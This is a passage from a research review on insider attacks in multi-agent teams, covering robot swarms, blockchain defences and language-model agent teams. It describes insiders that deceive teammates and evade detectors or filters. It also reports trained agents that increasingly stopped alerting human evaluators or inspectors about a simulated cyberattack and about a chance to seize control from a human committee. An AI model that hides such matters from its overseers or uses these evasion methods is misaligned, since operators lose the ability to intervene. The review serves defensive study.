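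The filter relied almost entirely on changes over time, and adding more features could make it much worse. It should therefore catch a sudden false jump in position easily, but a gradual drift would be harder to detect. The filter also cannot protect against a drone that truthfully reports a dangerous position, such as one directly in a neighbour's path. Because the simulation was two-dimensional, the neighbour could not climb out of the way.

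### What realistic simulators add

Realistic simulators measure harm in physical quantities that have meaning outside the game, such as a voltage of 1.06 per unit or a five-metre gap. An engineer can learn more from these than from a lost StarCraft battle. These simulators also include physical effects that an insider can exploit, such as the delay before a neighbour corrects the voltage, and team members who are unequal because of their positions.

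The evidence that these simulators are realistic varies widely, however. Li and colleagues describe all four as real-world environments, but they left out the traffic task based on Monaco because its junctions have different observations and actions. The remaining traffic-signal task uses an artificial road grid. The voltage simulator combines three years of demand from 232 Portuguese electricity customers with Belgian solar data on modified test networks, so its weather and demand are realistic, but no actual street has that combination.

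The recorded data also cover normal operation, and the researchers invented the bad members' behaviour, so the simulators cannot show how often inverters or drones fail in these ways. Most of the simulators lack the operators and protective equipment that would respond to an insider. Adding recorded faults and the equipment's real disconnection rules would make the results more useful to a power company than simulating more attacks would.

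Policies trained in the hand and drone simulators can in principle run on physical robot hands and drones. But an attack or defence will work outside the simulator only if the simulator matches the real machine's friction, delays and sensor errors closely enough.

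## Tests on physical robots

Researchers have rarely put an insider into a team of physical robots that learned to cooperate. Li and colleagues did so with the influence attack they also tried in StarCraft, and they believe theirs was the first test of an adversarial policy outside simulation. Larger physical experiments instead use swarms that follow hand-programmed rules, and most of the insiders in them send false reports of what they sense.

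### Ten small robots that had to gather

The team was ten e-puck2 robots, two-wheeled machines about 7 centimetres across. They started scattered around an indoor arena and had to gather in one place, a task called rendezvous. The team learned the task in a simulator with MAPPO. The researchers then froze the policies, loaded them onto the robots and gave one robot an insider policy that had also been trained in simulation.

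The insider's training reward grew with the distances between all the robots and included the usual extra reward for influencing teammates. The researchers compared this attack with the same four attacks as in StarCraft, three adapted from earlier work on two-player games and one from work on false observations. They ran each attack ten times on the physical robots.

The influence attack scored highest both in simulation and on hardware. On hardware, it scored an average of 5.43 higher than the best alternative, though Li and colleagues give no unit for this figure. Its advantage over each of the four alternatives was significant at the 5% level in paired t-tests.

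Photographs of the robots' final positions show that the influence attack's reported success consisted of drawing one honest robot away from the group. That robot joined the insider, while the other eight gathered as usual. Under the other four attacks, the insider drove away and all nine honest robots gathered. The photographs show one outcome per attack, so they don't show how many of the ten runs ended that way.

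A score based on distances can make one stray robot look like a large effect. Suppose ten robots form two tight groups 1 metre apart, and the score adds up the distances between all pairs. If the insider is alone, it is 1 metre from each of the other nine robots, so the total is 9. If one honest robot joins it, those two are each 1 metre from the other eight, and the total rises by 78% to 16.

The experiment separates two kinds of harm that were hard to tell apart in StarCraft, losing a member and having that member disrupt the others. The other four attacks had the same effect as a member leaving, and the team lost only that robot. Under the influence attack, the team also lost a robot that was working properly. But eight of the nine honest robots still completed the task, so the harm was much smaller than the collapse in win rates in StarCraft.

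For larger machines, the result proves only that learned influence can transfer from a simulator to physical robots. Rendezvous also makes the attack easier, because a robot trained to approach its teammates already tends to approach an insider. Warehouse robots on assigned routes would be less likely to follow a stray one, but the consequences would be more serious if they did. A 500-kilogram robot moving at 1.5 metres per second carries more than 300,000 times as much kinetic energy as an e-puck2, which weighs about 130 grams and reaches about 15 centimetres per second.

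### From the simulator to the floor

Robots usually learn in simulators because practice on hardware is slow. Ten thousand practice runs of two minutes each would take two weeks without a break, and the robots would need charging and repairs. An insider usually learns its attack in a simulator for the same reason.

Moving to hardware can weaken an insider that relies on precise timing. If its teammates' information is 0.2 seconds old, an insider moving at 15 centimetres per second is 3 centimetres from its last position known to them. At 2 metres per second, the error is 40 centimetres. Wheels also slip and sensors miss things, so an honest robot may not respond as it did in the simulator. An insider with a fixed policy cannot learn to correct for these differences.

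Insiders can also do more harm among physical robots than in a simulator where robots never get stuck, because honest physical robots make mistakes of their own. In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 12 robots use cameras to agree on the colour of a landmark. Some honest robots got stuck or misread the colour in poor light. A decision needed two-thirds of the swarm's voting weight, so if four insiders refused to vote, the eight honest robots had just enough weight to decide, and one stuck robot could delay the decision.

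Pacheco and colleagues narrowed the gap between simulation and reality by using measurements from physical robots in their simulator. When a simulated robot looked at a landmark, it received a colour reading chosen at random from those its physical counterpart had recorded. A simulator for training or testing an insider could include real sensor errors in the same way.

### Lying robots in programmed swarms

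*Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* found in simulation that existing methods for reaching agreement in a swarm can easily fail when some robots are Byzantine. It proposed using a blockchain, a shared record that every robot stores and no single robot can secretly alter. Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) tested this defence on up to 24 physical robots in *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*.

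The robots wandered over a floor of black and white tiles and estimated the share of white ones, which was 25%. The insiders always reported 0%. A robot had to deposit digital tokens to send an estimate. A program on the blockchain rewarded estimates within 10 percentage points of the swarm's current average and rejected the others. All robots received a basic income in tokens, but at longer and longer intervals, so the insiders eventually ran out and could no longer report.

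With nine insiders among the 24 robots, or 37.5%, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points. If honest robots reported 25% and insiders reported 0%, a plain average would be about 15.6%, an error of 9.4 points. The swarm took longer to settle on an answer, however. The researchers ran each setting five times on physical robots and 20 times in simulation, with similar results. In a longer simulated run, two honest robots that had sent inaccurate estimates early on earned far fewer tokens than the other honest ones.

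These insiders were easy to catch because their answer was so far from everyone else's. A smarter insider could report a number 9 points below the current average, just inside the limit. Suppose honest robots always report 25%, all reports count equally and a share $f$ of them come from insiders. The average $m$ then settles where

$$m = (1-f)\,25 + f\,(m-9), \qquad\text{so}\qquad m = 25 - \frac{9f}{1-f}.$$

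The swarm settles on an estimate of 22% if a quarter of the robots are insiders, and 16% if half are. If insiders make up more than about 53% of the swarm, the average falls more than 10 points below the honest reports. The program then rejects the honest robots, and the insiders can pull the estimate down to zero.

In *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO*, Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) simulated this attack on a swarm that new robots could join, and the attack did pull the estimate towards zero. Their alternative lets robots vote to expel one another. Each robot lists the members it suspects, and the swarm removes any robot that appears on at least half the lists and receives at least five votes. A newcomer can vote only after it has contributed a set number of valid estimates.

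A longer trial period protected the swarm better. In simulations that began with 12 honest robots and added only insiders, newcomers that could vote after contributing one estimate helped expel the honest robots and sometimes took over completely. When newcomers had to contribute ten estimates first, insiders still made up as much as 80% of the swarm at one point, but their share later fell below a third. A trial period is less useful against an insider that behaves well until it can vote.

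The researchers repeated a smaller version of this test on physical robots, starting with eight honest robots and allowing up to 24 at a time. The swarm's size changed roughly as it had in simulation. They ran each of the four combinations of insider type and trial period only once, so the results show that the system can run on real robots but not how often it succeeds.

Pacheco and colleagues' colour experiment has a stronger theoretical basis, because the robots' job is to agree on a piece of information and the two-thirds rule from the Byzantine generals problem therefore applies. Robots that vote with the majority gain tokens, which give them more weight in later votes. If decisions needed more than two-thirds of the voting weight, insiders with less than a third could block them by staying silent, and if decisions needed less, the same insiders could cast most of the votes behind a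 decision.

In 160 physical trials with one to four insiders, the swarm never agreed on a wrong answer. With one or two insiders, decisions took less than 50% longer, while three or four caused much longer delays. The researchers also ran 400 longer simulations with four insiders, exactly a third of the swarm. In five simulations, the insiders took control of more than 60% of the tokens. In the others, they lost influence, and the average decision time fell from 6 minutes to 3.7 after about five agreements.

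| Physical experiment | Honest robots' behaviour | Insiders | Runs per setting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Learned | 1 of 10 | 10 | One honest robot drawn away |
| Strobel and colleagues | Programmed | Up to 9 of 24 | 5 | Median error below 2.2 points |
| Pacheco and colleagues | Programmed | Up to 4 of 12 | 10 | No wrong agreements, but delays |
| Zakir and colleagues | Programmed | All newcomers to a group of 8 | 1 | Similar to simulation |

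The shares in the table are not directly comparable, because nine insiders that repeat the same obvious lie may be less dangerous than four that coordinate a clever one. The programmed swarms also had an easier defence, since they could leave a false number out of an average, whereas Li and colleagues' insider influenced its teammates by moving.

### Bribes between simulated robots

Some learning robots reward one another for cooperating, which gives an insider another way to interfere. *PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested this with TurtleBot3 robots in Gazebo, a robot simulator. In one task, a robot earned 10 points for leaving a room, but the door opened only if enough of the others pulled a lever. A robot lost 1 point each time it moved, so the robots had to learn to reward the ones that pulled the lever.

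The insider sent its teammates a large reward whatever they did. This obscured the useful rewards, and the team's success rate dropped sharply. The effect probably depends on the learning algorithm. Adding the same 1,000 points to every action's reward doesn't change which action is best, so an algorithm that subtracts the average reward before learning could remove much of the distortion.

Nikkhoo and colleagues also tested an insider that did nothing. With four robots and a lever that took two to pull, the team still had a high success rate because the three honest robots could complete the task without the insider. If the lever takes three, all the honest robots must pull it and none is free to leave through the door.

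The evidence from physical robots about false messages therefore comes from the programmed swarms. Rudzītis and Chiumento's message filter protected drones with learned policies, but those drones were simulated too.

### When the insider is in the way

In one of Pacheco and colleagues' physical attacks, the insiders blocked other robots' views and switched on blue lights to confuse their cameras. Three or four of them could form a wall in front of the landmark. The attack delayed decisions as much as the most disruptive voting attack, but the insiders lost their tokens more slowly. The researchers consider protection against physical interference an open problem and suggest that robots could report such attacks and vote on who was responsible.

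Engineers can also add safeguards that do not depend on the learned policy, such as speed limits, emergency stops and minimum distances between robots. The four physical experiments did not measure how well these safeguards contain an insider, but simple calculations show where they would help.

A speed limit is useful because collision energy grows with the square of speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. Like the conflict monitor at a road junction, the limit has to be outside the attacker's control, for example in a separate motor controller.

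Minimum distances are harder to enforce when only the honest robots obey them. Suppose an honest robot moves at 1 metre per second, takes 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It stops after 0.45 metres and 0.7 seconds. An insider approaching head-on at the same speed covers another 0.7 metres in that time, so the robots need to start at least 1.15 metres apart for the honest one to stop before they meet. If the insider moves at 2 metres per second, they need 1.85 metres. At either distance, the insider can still keep going and hit the stationary robot.

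The same rule can make a blockade easier. Robots 7 centimetres wide cannot pass through narrower gaps, so four parked insiders can close a passage up to 63 centimetres wide, counting the four robots and the five gaps around them. If honest robots must also stay 5 centimetres away from everything, they need 17-centimetre gaps, and the same four insiders can close a passage up to 113 centimetres wide. The honest robots may need permission to break the rule at very low speed, or a person to clear the way.

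An emergency stop works best against a moving robot on the ground. It does not remove a blockade, because a stopped insider still takes up space. Cutting power to a drone's motors would make it fall, and a robot arm that loses power might drop what it is holding unless its brakes and gripper stay locked. An insider that can trigger a stop for the whole team can also easily keep the team from working.

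When robots share a load, a safe stop may also require the honest robots to carry more than usual. Suppose four robots hold the corners of a rigid, evenly loaded 40-kilogram platform, each supporting 10 kilograms. If one lets go, its two neighbours must each support 20 kilograms, while the robot at the opposite corner supports almost nothing. Robots that can hold twice their normal share could keep the platform level long enough to lower it. They would need still more capacity if the insider pulled down on its corner instead of letting go.

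## Experiments with teams of language-model agents

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing. A language-model agent uses one to choose actions, such as running code or sending a message. Teams of these agents write software, search for information and work on mathematical problems, and they can also contain an insider. Findings about teams of small learned controllers apply only partly to them, because the two kinds of team learn to cooperate in different ways and respond differently to a suspect.

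### What changes when the members can talk

Most language-model teams have never trained together. A developer takes a trained model, starts several copies and gives each a written role, such as programmer or tester. The copies share a neural network, like drones with a common policy, but they have not learned to rely on particular teammates. They communicate in ordinary language, so an agent can give a persuasive reason for a false claim. They can also discuss who might be lying, whereas the StarCraft marines could suspect a teammate only after training with insiders.

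Language-model agents are also less predictable. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) argues that classical Byzantine fault tolerance assumes deterministic, verifiable agents, whereas language-model agents give varying answers for reasons that are hard to inspect. More precisely, the classical theory requires only loyal generals to follow the procedure exactly and lets traitors do anything. An honest language-model agent may fail to follow it exactly. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) therefore counts both honest errors and sabotage as Byzantine.

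Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, tested groups with and without insiders. Each honest member started with a number, and the group had up to 50 rounds to agree on any one of these numbers. The members had no reason to prefer one number, and every message reached everybody. Without insiders, an ordinary program could solve this in one exchange by having everyone adopt the lowest number. But in 600 such runs, two fairly small models reached a valid agreement 41.6% of the time, and the larger of the two succeeded in 67.4% of its runs. For both models together, the success rate fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen.

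The researchers then used the larger model and added one to four insiders to eight honest members. The groups agreed less often, mostly because they ran out of time, and they rarely ended with an invalid result. A run stopped when two-thirds of all members voted to stop, so the eight honest votes were enough even with four insiders. The insiders could therefore prevent agreement only by keeping the honest members from settling on one number or from recognising that they had.

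### Training a language-model team together

Some researchers do train these teams by reinforcement learning, and they share out the reward in different ways. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, chose the simplest. One agent acts as chief executive and hires up to eight specialists, who share files and a message board. All of them run the same network and differ only in their instructions and in what they have read and done. Apart from a few penalties, for example for malformed commands, the team's return is the sum of the rewards earned by every member $k$ at every step $t$:

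$$R = \sum_k \sum_t r_{k,t}.$$

For most tasks, the algorithm runs 16 attempts and compares each return with the average. If the average is 50 and one attempt earns 60, training favours everything the team members wrote in that attempt, including the work of a specialist who made the result worse. This credit-assignment problem is extreme because a single attempt can run to millions of words and word fragments. Training still raised the average score on 16 benchmarks outside the training set from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 updates.

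Other methods give members more specific feedback. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a reward for each role to a weighted team reward. For a programmer and a tester, the team reward is the share of trusted tests that the program passes. In *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026), one model plays every member and earns rewards for individual statements, requests and private answers. *TeamGym* (2026), by contrast, rewards only the team's final decision. In its tests of eight models, splitting crucial information among the members lowered the success rate by 22.9 percentage points compared with giving it all to one model, even though the teams had no insider.

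A shared reward becomes noisier as the team grows, because each member's feedback also reflects the luck of all the others. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) compares the shared reward with an estimate of how the result would change if one member were removed. The estimate had 41% as much noise as the shared reward in a team of three and 9% as much in a team of nine. In teams of nine, agents trained on individual credit beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. In teams of three, a less noisy reward brought no improvement.

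Such estimates might also help find a saboteur, since removing the saboteur should improve the result. But they would miss an insider that works honestly while the developers measure its contribution.

### Chains, hierarchies and open discussion

The damage from a faulty member depends partly on who checks its work. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, put one faulty member into each of six existing teams of agents. They either rewrote its role so that it made subtle mistakes or altered its messages directly. The teams wrote code, solved arithmetic puzzles, translated sentences and judged the quality of answers.

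| Team structure | How the work flows | Average drop in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | A top member reviews the work of several others | 5.5% |
| All-to-all | Members exchange messages in both directions | 10.5% |
| Chain | Each member passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

(In their conclusion, Huang and colleagues give drops of 12.1% and 9.2% for the hierarchies, one for each way of introducing errors, without explaining the difference.)

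The researchers attribute the hierarchies' advantage to the top member seeing several answers to the same question, so one bad answer does less harm. The chain lacks this redundancy when only one member writes the code. The comparison also favours hierarchies because the faulty member was never the one at the top. In separate tests on two other systems, corrupting a member that gave instructions did more harm than corrupting one that carried them out.

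The mix of tasks may also explain part of the gap. Performance fell by 22.6% in programming and 4.7% in translation. One of the two chain systems and one of the two all-to-all systems did only programming.

Adding a false comment that the bug had been fixed could mislead all six systems into accepting faulty code. A voltage controller can't be misled this way because it has no input that could carry such a claim.

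Two remedies nevertheless recovered most of the lost accuracy. A three-member chain normally solved 76.2% of its programming problems, but only 43.3% when one member was made faulty by rewriting its role. Telling the members to challenge one another's work raised this to 70.7%. Adding an inspector to correct messages instead raised it to 74.4%, and using both remedies raised it to 75.0%. With no faulty member, the team with both remedies solved 76.8%, so the checking did not reduce its accuracy. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are now old, and newer ones may make or catch different errors.

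### A broken promise in the stag hunt

Unlike code, which other agents can test, a promise can be checked only after someone has relied on it. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026) studies this problem with the stag hunt, a standard game about trust. In each round, four agents announce one word each and then choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If all four hunt the stag, each earns 10 points. An agent that hunts a hare always earns 3, and one that hunts the stag earns nothing if any other agent hunts a hare.

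The four agents ran on different models and saw everything that had happened in earlier rounds. The insider was a simple script that always announced "stag". These are the percentages of honest members that hunted the stag, with 20 five-round games for each condition:

| What the insiders did | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insider | 98 | 91 | 86 | 86 | 85 |
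| One always hunted a hare | 98 | 43 | 43 | 27 | 38 |
| Two always hunted hares | 100 | 23 | 30 | 30 | 33 |
| One hunted a hare half the time | 97 | 62 | 50 | 48 | 48 |

If one member always hunts a hare, nobody can earn the 10 points, so the honest members do best by hunting hares too. They were therefore right to cooperate less, but they still cooperated too much. Honest members earned 8.0 points per round without an insider and 1.5 with one. They would have earned 3 with an insider if they had always hunted hares, so 5.0 of the 6.5 lost points were unavoidable and the other 1.5 came from continuing to trust the insider.

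The models differed in ways the average does not show. After the first betrayal, Mixtral and DeepSeek hunted hares for the rest of every game, while Qwen and Llama seldom did. In one final round, Qwen wrote in its reasoning that a player had consistently hunted hares, but it took the repeated promises as a possible sign of growing trust and hunted the stag again.

The insider that broke its promise half the time led the honest members into a different mistake. Had all three kept hunting the stag, they would have earned 5 points per round on average, which is better than a hare. Suppose instead that each honest member hunts the stag with probability $c$, independently of the others. For any one of them, the stag is the better choice only if

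$$10 \times 0.5 \times c^2 > 3,$$

which requires $c$ to be above about 77%. Cooperation had already fallen to 62% by the second round. The honest members averaged 2.37 points, less than they would have earned by hunting only hares. Compared with the best they could have done, they lost more through their own response to the unreliable insider (2.6 points) than to the one that always defected (1.5).

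El Mir and colleagues also limited which announcements each agent could see, this time without an insider. In some games they told the agents about the limits. The table shows the percentage of rounds in which all four agents hunted the stag.

| Whose words an agent saw | Told about the limits | Not told |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's | 70 | 100 |
| Two neighbours' (ring) | 5 | 100 |
| Only the central agent's, which saw everyone's (star) | 0 | 80 |

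The researchers conclude that knowing about the hidden messages, rather than losing information, destroyed cooperation. But the "told" instructions also asked agents to consider what unseen players might have said and whether it was safe to cooperate, and the other version left out the number of players. In the first row, where no messages were hidden, cooperation was 30 percentage points lower in the "told" version. The wording clearly mattered, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the network.

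When the team included an insider, honest members hunted the stag 50% of the time if everyone saw all the messages. In the star network, they did so 13% of the time with the insider at the centre and 28% with it elsewhere. El Mir and colleagues say the network compounded the insider's damage. However, honest members of the star hunted the stag only 24% of the time even without an insider. Their greater caution also helped them when an insider was present, as they earned 2.6 points per round with the insider at the centre and 2.2 with it elsewhere, compared with 1.5 when everyone saw all the messages.

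Training on a team reward does not necessarily make agents more willing to risk cooperating. Zarov and colleagues tested successive versions of their model in an eight-player stag hunt that required at least six players to cooperate. With no insider present, the share choosing the stag fell from 98% to 56% during training, and the agents referred more often in their reasoning to the safety of the guaranteed payoff.

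### Whether honest members catch an insider

Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester (2026), in *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters*, measured how much suspicion harms a team's play in chess. Four agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro analysed four possible moves, discussed them and voted. The researchers scored the final position of each game in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). Some insiders argued for bad moves using strategies that a search had selected for doing harm and escaping detection.

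| Arrangement | No insider | Insider with a selected strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary team | +198 | −284.5 |
| Members warned that one might be an insider | +46.5 | +145 |
| Members shown a detector's suspicions | +93 | +30.5 |
| Detector expels suspects silently | Not in the main comparison | +262 |

The figures are medians of 20 games. An agent playing alone scored 0, so the ordinary team gained almost two pawns by working together. Replacing one member with an honest but weak player lowered the score by 107, while the insider lowered it by 482.5. Deception therefore did far more harm here than the loss of a competent member, a comparison missing from the StarCraft experiment with the hijacked Stalker.

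The warning helped when there was an insider and hurt when there was not. Treating the medians as averages gives a rough idea of when it is worthwhile. If $p$ is the chance that a game has an insider, the warning helps when

$$46.5(1-p) + 145p > 198(1-p) - 284.5p,$$

or when $p$ is above about 26%. Few developers would expect an insider that often.

Warned agents accused honest teammates and sometimes themselves, and they produced 57% more reasoning text. The detector could also mislead agents by reporting that no teammate looked suspicious. After such a report, honest members who had backed the best move against the majority gave in 85% of the time, compared with 31% without the report. Some agents took a low suspicion score as evidence that a teammate was good at chess.

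In the number-agreement experiment by Berdoz and colleagues, the larger model succeeded in 75.4% of runs without a warning about insiders and 59.1% of runs with one, although neither group of runs contained an insider. The instructions without the warning told agents that everyone was honest, which may explain part of the gap. Asking members to challenge one another's work did little harm in the programming teams that Huang and colleagues tested. Checking work may be less disruptive than looking for an insider, though the two studies used different models and tasks.

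Silent expulsion worked best in chess. The detector was a small, separate language model that read the discussion without taking part. It flagged the insider in only about a third of its turns, but one detection was enough because expulsion lasted for the rest of the game. It removed the insider in 89% of games, after seven moves on average, and expelled only one honest member across all 20. Gemini itself missed 61% of the insiders when the researchers asked it to judge complete discussions.

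Le Mercier and colleagues trained the detector on earlier strategies from the same search, which may have made later ones easier to recognise. A simpler detector based on word pairs became almost useless once the insiders adapted to it. The researchers caution that their results come from one model and one task.

Other experiments found much less damage. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026), one member received the worst possible ranking of items for surviving on the Moon or at sea and was told to sabotage the team. The team's performance hardly fell. The proposed explanation is that members compromise, which dilutes a saboteur's ranking just as it dilutes an expert's. This dilution isn't possible in the stag hunt, where one player choosing hare is enough to ruin the round.

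Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, claim that language-model agents are more sceptical of false messages than traditional agents, and that a team of seven can tolerate six malicious members. Their initial evidence is weak because they chose ten questions per task and the faulty members seem to have been weaker models that often answered correctly. In the mathematics task, 63% to 71% of the members' first answers were right. If six of the seven had always answered wrongly, that figure could not have exceeded 14%.

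Agents that recognise an insider may not tell anyone outside the team. Zarov and colleagues created a scenario, based on the July 2026 incident with OpenAI's agents, in which some members pressed the others to join a simulated cyberattack. None of the others joined, but the share of runs in which an agent alerted the human evaluators fell from 77% after 50 training updates to 20% after 100, and to zero by update 186.

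Agents also largely stopped reporting concerns in a scenario where they could take control from a human committee. After 50 updates, an agent raised a concern with an independent inspector in every run, but from update 100 onwards this happened in at most 7% of runs. In a third scenario, at least 99% of agents refused to sign a doctored safety report throughout training. The share who also told the regulator fell from 68% to 36%, returned to 68% and ended at 53%.

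The researchers suggest that reporting declined because training never rewarded it. They did not train a single agent on the same tasks for comparison, so something other than the shared reward could have caused the decline. If agents refuse to join an insider but tell nobody, their operators still cannot intervene.

### Small controllers as a model of language-model teams

MARL offers exact rewards, easy repetition and, in small problems, a computable worst case. The stag hunt shows why the worst case is useful to know. Honest members can guarantee themselves 3 points per round by hunting only hares, whatever the insider does, so 3 is the security value. The language-model agents earned half of that against the constant defector. Without this benchmark, a cooperation rate of 50% could look like either admirable persistence or excessive suspicion.

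Sun and Wang say their theory is relevant to teams built from foundation models, where malicious text could compromise a member. But the worst case becomes impossible to calculate when agents act through language, so researchers can study only the attacks they can find. The five traffic signals had only 32 joint actions, while four agents that each choose one word from a vocabulary of 10,000 have $10^{16}$, and real agents write whole paragraphs.

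MARL can help with that search. *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems* (2026) compares an insider that merely has hostile instructions with one that uses reinforcement learning and a model of how honest agents behave. The honest agents try to gather at one point on a line, much as the e-puck2 robots did in an arena.

Experiments with small networks are also much cheaper to repeat. The 2025 robustness study ran 82,620 experiments, while the stag-hunt and chess studies used 20 games per condition. Generating the chess benchmark with a single model cost about $1,100. Small networks are therefore better for separating the effects of many design choices, provided those effects don't depend on language.

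The wording of a task often affects how language-model agents behave, as the stag hunt showed. A controller that receives only queue lengths has no equivalent weakness, but it also lacks the general knowledge that lets a language-model agent suspect a teammate without any training, which can help or harm the team.

Defences may not carry over to language-model teams either. StarCraft teams that trained under the Wolfpack attack kept their normal win rate, whereas the chess team played about 150 centipawns worse when it was warned and everyone was honest. Those results are hard to compare because a warning is only an instruction, not training. A closer test would train a language-model team with saboteurs in some runs, which Zarov and colleagues' method could allow.

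A deployed language model usually has fixed weights, which weakens the objection that MARL policies stay fixed after training. Both kinds of agent can still respond to what they have just observed. The stag-hunt agents changed their choices after one betrayal without any retraining. The larger difference is that a language-model agent can follow instructions that nobody anticipated during training, while a marine can only choose among a few moves.

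MARL is most useful for designing experiments, such as comparing an insider with a weak or missing member and measuring how much harm comes from the honest members' response. It is a poor basis for predicting how a particular language-model team will behave. Even the same model can behave differently with different partners. After a betrayal, GPT-4o switched permanently to hunting hares in all 27 of its games in two four-member line-ups, but in only 10 of 27 games in groups of five and six.

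## Deployed systems and recorded incidents

In experiments, researchers choose the team, the insider and the attack. Deployed systems could show how often insiders appear and how operators cope with them, but only if those systems use teams of learned agents. Many products sold as AI do not, because a central program plans for every machine or each machine follows rules that an engineer wrote. An insider can exploit what its teammates have learned only if the team's members learned their policies and choose their own actions.

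### What is in service

Most adaptive traffic signals still run on engineers' rules, as SCOOT and SCATS do. In Surtrac, which began in Pittsburgh in 2012, each junction plans its own timings with a scheduling algorithm rather than a learned policy, and sends its neighbours a forecast of the cars it will release. Google's Green Light learns traffic patterns from Google Maps data, but it only suggests new timings, which city engineers accept or reject. The British company VivaCity came closer to the simulated teams of learning agents in 2020, when it began trials of reinforcement learning at live junctions in Greater Manchester.

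Warehouse robots are far more numerous but less independent. Amazon announced its millionth robot in 2025, along with DeepFleet, a learned model that helps coordinate the whole fleet's movements. Each robot mostly follows the route it receives. Ocado also centrally directs the robots in its automated grocery warehouses in Britain. In July 2021, three of them collided at a site in south-east London and started a fire, which gives an idea of the damage a robot that left its route could do.

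On power grids, home solar inverters usually follow a fixed curve that sets their response to local voltage. Companies combine thousands of home batteries into "virtual power plants", where a central program decides when they charge and discharge. That program may use learned forecasts of demand and sunshine, but the batteries only carry out its instructions.

Mobile networks may be closer to a team of learned agents. Base stations have long followed rules to adjust their power and pass calls to one another, and equipment makers have begun to use reinforcement learning to set antenna tilt. Such a tool can apply one learned policy separately to each cell, the area an antenna covers. If one antenna pointed the wrong way, neighbouring cells might change their settings to fill the gap in coverage. Operators publish little about how they train these tools or whether the cells share a reward.

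Drones at light shows fly paths that a computer worked out before take-off. Military suppliers advertise swarms whose members coordinate in flight, but they rarely disclose how they developed the software, so a swarm trained with multi-agent reinforcement learning could be in service without public evidence.

| Domain | What is deployed | Do members learn and act separately? | Plausible harm from one insider |
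|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signals | Rule-based systems, learned suggestions, small trials of reinforcement learning | Rarely | A queue that blocks neighbouring junctions |
| Automated taxis | Many copies of one learned driving system | They act separately, but apparently do not train as a team | A blocked lane or a collision |
| Warehouse robots | Central routing, some of it learned | Mostly no | A blocked aisle, a collision or a fire |
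| Drone light shows | Precomputed paths | No | A crash into other drones or the crowd |
| Military drone swarms | Coordination in flight, according to suppliers | Not publicly known | A collision or a false target |
| Power grids | Fixed voltage rules and central schedules | Mostly no | High voltage on one street, lost solar output |
| Mobile networks | Rule-based tuning, some learned antenna settings | Possibly, in some tools | Interference or a gap in coverage |

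The harms in the last column are estimates that assume ordinary safeguards, such as speed limits on robots, keep working.

### A hundred cars near Nashville

In November 2022, researchers put a fleet of cars with learned controllers into ordinary traffic. Vanderbilt University's *World's largest open-track traffic experiment being conducted in Nashville Nov. 14–18* (2022) announced that 100 "AI-equipped" cars would drive on a four-mile stretch of Interstate 24 on five weekday mornings. The CIRCLES Consortium, a group of universities working with Nissan, Toyota, General Motors and the Tennessee transport department, wanted to smooth out stop-and-go waves. These form when one driver brakes a little, the next brakes slightly harder, and cars farther back come to a halt. A car that keeps a steadier speed can absorb part of the wave.

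Only part of the control was learned. A central speed planner used live traffic data to recommend a speed for each car. A controller in each car then turned the recommendation into an acceleration or a new cruise-control setting. Depending on the car and the configuration, this controller was a policy trained by reinforcement learning, an optimisation that looked a short time ahead, or an explicit formula. The term "AI-equipped" therefore covered both learned and conventional control.

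The researchers trained the learned version as a single agent in simulation and then ran copies of it on the road. It had not learned to depend on the other automated cars, so an insider would have had little trust to exploit. A hijacked car that kept braking hard would have started new waves, but the other automated cars would have responded to it as they would to any erratic driver on the highway. A corrupted speed planner would probably have been worse, because it could have sent bad recommendations to the whole fleet at once.

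### Taxis that stopped together

Automated taxis operate daily and on a larger scale. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, had more than 2,500 vehicles at the end of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the company was putting cars into 15 US cities. Each car's task is to carry its own passengers safely, so the fleet resembles many copies of one agent more than a team with a shared reward. It therefore provides useful evidence of what happens when every member has the same weakness.

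On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they occasionally send a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that the answers came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service and resumed it a day later.

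If the remote staff can answer 100 requests a minute and a blackout raises the number cars send from 60 a minute to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a minute. After ten minutes, 500 cars are waiting, and the next car to request help will wait five minutes. No car in this example is faulty, and stopping to request help is sensible for one car at one dark junction. The jam forms because many cars need the same small group of people at once.

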